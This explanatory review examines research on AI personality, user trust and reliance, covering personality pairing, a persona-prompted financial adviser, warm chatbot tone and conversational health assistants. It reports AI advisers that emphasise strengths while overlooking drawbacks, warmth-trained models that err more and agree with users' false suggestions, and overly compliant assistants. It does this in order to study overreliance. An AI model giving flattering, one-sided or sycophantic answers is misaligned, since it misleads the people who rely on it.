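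| Openness | Agreeableness | worse text |
| Agreeableness | Extraversion | worse text |
| Agreeableness | Openness | worse images |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | better text |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness or openness | better text and images |
| Openness | Conscientiousness | better text |

Matching an AI's personality to the user's does not generally work better. Ju and Aral describe benefits for only two of the five possible matches, extraversion and conscientiousness. They conclude that similarity and difference are "too coarse" to predict which pairings work. For example, a conscientious AI helped people high in openness but hindered extraverted and neurotic people.

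#### What the pairing effects mean

Ju and Aral write that the three worst pairings "reduced ad quality" by the amounts in the table, but those figures are differences between effects. Their regression puts a person's extraversion on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares a highly conscientious AI with a careless one. If the conscientious AI improved the least extraverted people's advertisements by 0.10 SD, it would worsen the most extraverted people's by 0.29 SD, a difference of 0.39 SD. Between people at 0.4 and 0.6 on the scale, the difference would be only 0.08 SD.

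The prompts also changed the AI's behaviour very little. Measures of its messages, such as how often it asked permission or used exclamation marks, differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations between the high and low versions of a trait. These slight changes had larger effects on the advertisements, which is a little surprising, so the results for individual pairings need to be replicated before anyone builds a product on them. Ju and Aral expect the exact effects to depend on the model and the task.

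In the chat logs of each of the three worst pairings, the AI pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more than an AI with the opposite level of the trait. This suggests that some people did worse work because the AI was too compliant, though the differences were small and a language model labelled the chats.

To test whether advertisements with better ratings got better results, Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X. An increase of one SD in text quality was associated with a 7.0% higher click rate. They multiply this by 0.39, the effect of pairing on all three ratings combined, to estimate that pairing leads to about 2.7% more clicks. This estimate is indirect, and it applies a figure for text alone to the combined effect. Ju and Aral also have a commercial interest, as they founded Pairium AI, a company that develops personalized AI for joint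 work, according to Antipov (2026), *Человеку и ИИ нужна «химия»* (a Russian news report whose title means "Humans and AI need 'chemistry'").

Ju and Aral asked participants to rate the teamwork, including communication, mutual support and effort, but did not ask about trust. No pairing had a significant effect on these ratings after correction for the number of tests. The largest estimates for the social side of teamwork were about 0.20 SD, so there may be small effects that the experiment could not detect. If the results hold up, people who choose an AI personality by how good the collaboration feels may not find the one that improves their work.

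## Reliance on personable systems when they are wrong

People's ratings of an assistant may have little to do with how well they work with it, and this matters most when the assistant is wrong. Reliance is what a user does with an answer: accepts it, checks it or rejects it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI. They define overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice, and each can be expressed as a rate:

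overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Reliance is calibrated when both rates are low. A rise in average trust doesn't show whether either rate has changed. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a friendlier version raises users' trust from 4.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. The table shows two invented outcomes consistent with that rise.

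| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 16 of 80 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 74 |
| Friendlier version, outcome A | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 80 |
| Friendlier version, outcome B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 |

Users accept six more right answers in outcome A and six more wrong answers in outcome B. They agree with the assistant 80 times in both cases, so counting agreements doesn't distinguish them. Trust could also rise without any change in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust.

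A score for appropriate decisions can mislead if it combines responses to correct and incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. This difference was not significant, so the explanations did not measurably help participants tell good advice from bad.

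Users may also agree with an answer they already believed, so 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had people decide both before and after they saw the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one measure calculated from these two decisions, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to the AI's. Researchers can then count separately how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

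### An extraverted financial adviser

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* that people trusted an extraverted adviser more than a conscientious one, although the extraverted adviser gave worse guidance. Both advisers were Llama 3.1 8B with a trait prompt. The extraverted one was also high in agreeableness and openness, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. The conscientious one had the opposite level of all five traits.

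This comparison used data from 31 of the 32 people recruited, and each participant tried both advisers. Participants played an investor from a short written story, such as someone who wants regular income from established companies. The adviser asked about their preferences, then discussed four stocks with them, one at a time. Afterwards, participants ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them. A financial expert had already scored each stock against the investor's preferences, so a higher correlation between the participant's ranking and the expert's meant better guidance.

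The table shows the main results. The ratings are on seven-point scales, and p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

| Measure | Extraverted | Conscientious | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | not reported |
| Emotional trust | 5.15 | 5.04 | 0.600 |
| Emotional trust, if both advisers had understood the preferences | 5.24 | 4.71 | 0.034 |
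| Trust in the adviser's competence | 6.08 | 5.96 | 0.538 |
| Willingness to use the adviser | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |

The evidence for greater trust in the extraverted adviser is thin, though the preference for using it is better supported. Across all participants, emotional trust (feeling content to rely on the adviser) was almost the same for both advisers. It differed significantly only when both advisers had correctly identified at least half of the investor's preferences, and the published averages imply that this group had just 17 people. Takayanagi and colleagues made 14 comparisons of this kind. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about even.

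The difference in guidance is also uncertain. With only four stocks, individual correlations vary widely. If people ranked the stocks at random, their correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.58. With about 30 people in each group, the difference between the averages would then have a standard error of about 0.15, slightly more than the observed gap of 0.14.

The other half of the study shows more clearly how poorly trust can track quality. In it, 29 people compared an adviser that had their stated preferences in its prompt with one that didn't. The correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.31 with the preferences and 0.11 without them, and it reached 0.48 when the adviser had understood the preferences correctly. Yet participants gave both advisers the same average competence rating, 5.69.

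The two personalities also gave different advice. The extraverted adviser used more positive words, and Takayanagi and colleagues found that it dwelt on a stock's strengths and overlooked serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser used more negative and uncertain words and gave a more balanced view. Seven participants described the extraverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as less confident. An adviser could presumably be cheerful and still mention a company's debts, so the worse guidance may be a fault of this particular prompt. Because the advice differed, the study can't show whether people rely more on the same advice when it comes in a friendlier tone.

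### The same answers in a warm tone

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, kept a chatbot's answers the same and changed only its tone. They predicted that people would still rely on the chatbot too much or too little when they could check its answers, and that their existing attitudes to chatbots would affect whether they checked. They also predicted that a warm style would make people agree with the chatbot more, including when it was wrong.

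The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Its answer was already on the screen when they saw each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. For example, one question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but some participants saw the chatbot answer Venezuela.

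The warm chatbot gave the neutral chatbot's answers, rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", include emojis and emotional words, and end with a friendly offer to continue. Participants could also click a web search button or use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

#### Agreement and checking

When the chatbot was wrong, a warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant chose its answer (p = 0.030). A typical participant in the statistical model would accept about 53% of wrong answers instead of 35%. The estimate is imprecise, since the published figures are compatible with odds between 1.1 and 3.9 times as high.

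Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (1.9 times the odds, p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, which would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance. This is tentative, because the effect across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077).

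Another weakness is that the analysis adjusts for participants' confidence and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, both of which they rated after answering. If the warm tone influenced those ratings, adjusting for them could distort the estimate of the tone's effect.

Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, even on questions the chatbot got wrong. This is compatible with greater agreement with the chatbot because each question had four options. Someone who rejected Venezuela could still choose another wrong country, so a warm tone could move people from one wrong answer to another.

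Warmth also did not significantly change whether participants messaged the chatbot, opened another AI tool or visited an ordinary website. It therefore seems to affect how people choose between answers rather than whether they check them. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth influences the choice when sources conflict, without people noticing. Only seven participants mentioned the warm tone when asked how they had decided, and four of them saw it as a negative. However, people can notice an influence without mentioning it.

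#### Who relied most

Trust in chatbots was one of the strongest predictors of overreliance. Compared with a participant of average trust, one whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer and about a fifteenth of the odds of opening an ordinary website. But trusting participants also did better when the chatbot was right. The two effects cancelled out, so trust had no significant relationship with accuracy across all six questions.

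Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who caught the chatbot in a mistake might therefore have reported less trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI.

Participants who felt familiar with a topic also accepted more wrong answers, perhaps because the answers sounded like something they had heard before. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong. Participants who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" didn't check more than others did, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

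Checking was mostly habitual. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for every question and 63 never did. Visiting more of these sites did not predict accuracy, possibly because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues therefore recommend consulting them. But individual participants were no more accurate on questions for which they opened more AI pages than usual, so people who use several AI tools may simply be better at such questions.

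The experiment probably exaggerates how often people get wrong answers, since few would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Many people also dropped out when they learned they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical users.

### False health information in a conversational style

A personable manner includes conversational style as well as warmth. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*) varied how conversational an AI health assistant was while it gave people false information. Penn State University describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new product. Each sent the assistant one question from a list, read its reply and rated how credible it was. One of the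 false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this through the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. In their account, a conversational reply makes people less likely to think this way, so they trust the reply more.

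In an earlier conference version with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar proposed a different mechanism, in which the conversational style increased trust by strengthening the "social presence heuristic", the impression of dealing with a social being. Both mechanisms could be at work. But the experiment randomly varied the style, not what people thought about machines, so it supports the effect on trust better than it supports either explanation.

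#### What the verification tools changed

Liao and Sundar also assigned participants to one of four versions of the assistant:

- no way to verify the information
- a small icon warning that it might be incorrect
- a button that participants had to click to check the information before they could continue
- the same kind of button, but optional

The icon alone made no difference. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it.

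People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, so the optional button could look more effective than it is. The compulsory button is a fairer test because sceptical and trusting people both had to use it. It may also be more useful, since the people who trusted chatbots most in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues were the least likely to look elsewhere. An optional check may therefore miss the users who need it most.

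All the health information was false, so the study can measure only overreliance. A tool that made people doubt everything would have produced the same fall in trust. To show that verification improves calibration, researchers would have to include true information and find that people still accept it after checking.

### Checking in everyday use

Many chatbot answers give users little to check them against. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 answers from real conversations, each with the user's next message. Among the answers that made a claim or recommendation the user could check, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, 28.7% of the time. They probably checked more often than this, since the records don't show whether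 they looked something up elsewhere. The conversations date from 2025 or earlier, and chatbots with web search may now show more links.

Companies more often rely on a standing disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a disclaimer with a series of cards explaining specific risks, in an experiment on health information with 500 people. The cards lowered trust in language models by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones.

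Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model; confidence was higher only among participants who knew more about AI. Trust fell most among those who knew less, which may be desirable, because without the cards they trusted the models more than better-informed participants did. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone accepted fewer wrong answers or more right ones, so the cards may have improved people's judgement or only made them warier.

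In the work Raees and Papangelis reviewed, showing how uncertain the AI was had no effect on appropriate reliance. They found better results for second opinions and for methods that make people think before accepting an answer. A personable manner might complicate the use of uncertainty statements further, because in *Rel-A.I* (2024) a model's warmth affected how people relied on the same expressions of certainty or uncertainty. A phrase such as "I'm not sure" may not have the same effect in the assistant's own voice as in a neutral one, so developers should test it in that voice.

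### More errors and more acceptance

A warm personality can lead users to accept more wrong answers because the model may make more mistakes and users may accept a larger share of them. The example below uses the 7.43-point rise in error rate that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training. All the other numbers are invented.

Suppose an assistant gets 20% of questions wrong and users accept half of its wrong answers. Then 10% of all its answers are both wrong and accepted. Now suppose warmth training raises the error rate to 27.43% and the friendlier tone raises acceptance of wrong answers to 60%. The 10% share rises to 0.2743 × 0.60, or about 16.5%. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

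| | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong and accepted, of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| More errors only | 27.43% | 50% | 13.7% |
| More acceptance only | 20% | 60% | 12.0% |
| Both | 27.43% | 60% | 16.5% |

The extra errors alone add 3.7 percentage points, and the greater acceptance alone adds 2.0. The remaining 0.7 points or so come from users also accepting a larger share of the extra errors. An accuracy test would detect only the rise in errors, while an experiment that gives both groups the same answers, like that of Yazan and colleagues, would detect only the rise in acceptance.

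Warmth might also make users more likely to accept right answers. If, for example, they accepted 80% of right answers before the training and 88% afterwards, the right answers they accepted would go from 64% of all answers to 63.9%, because the greater acceptance would only make up for the warm assistant's lower accuracy.

The calculation assumes that users accept the extra errors as readily as the others, which may not be true. Warm models make more mistakes when a user suggests a false answer, and people are especially likely to accept an answer they already believe. If users accepted 90% of the extra errors and 60% of the rest, 18.7% of all answers would be wrong and accepted.

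A verification tool can lower users' acceptance of wrong answers, but it doesn't make the model give fewer of them. If a tool brought acceptance of wrong answers down to 50%, users of the warm assistant would still get and accept a wrong answer 13.7% of the time. To return to the original 10%, they would have to accept only about 36% of its wrong answers, which means spotting mistakes considerably better than they did before the assistant became warm.
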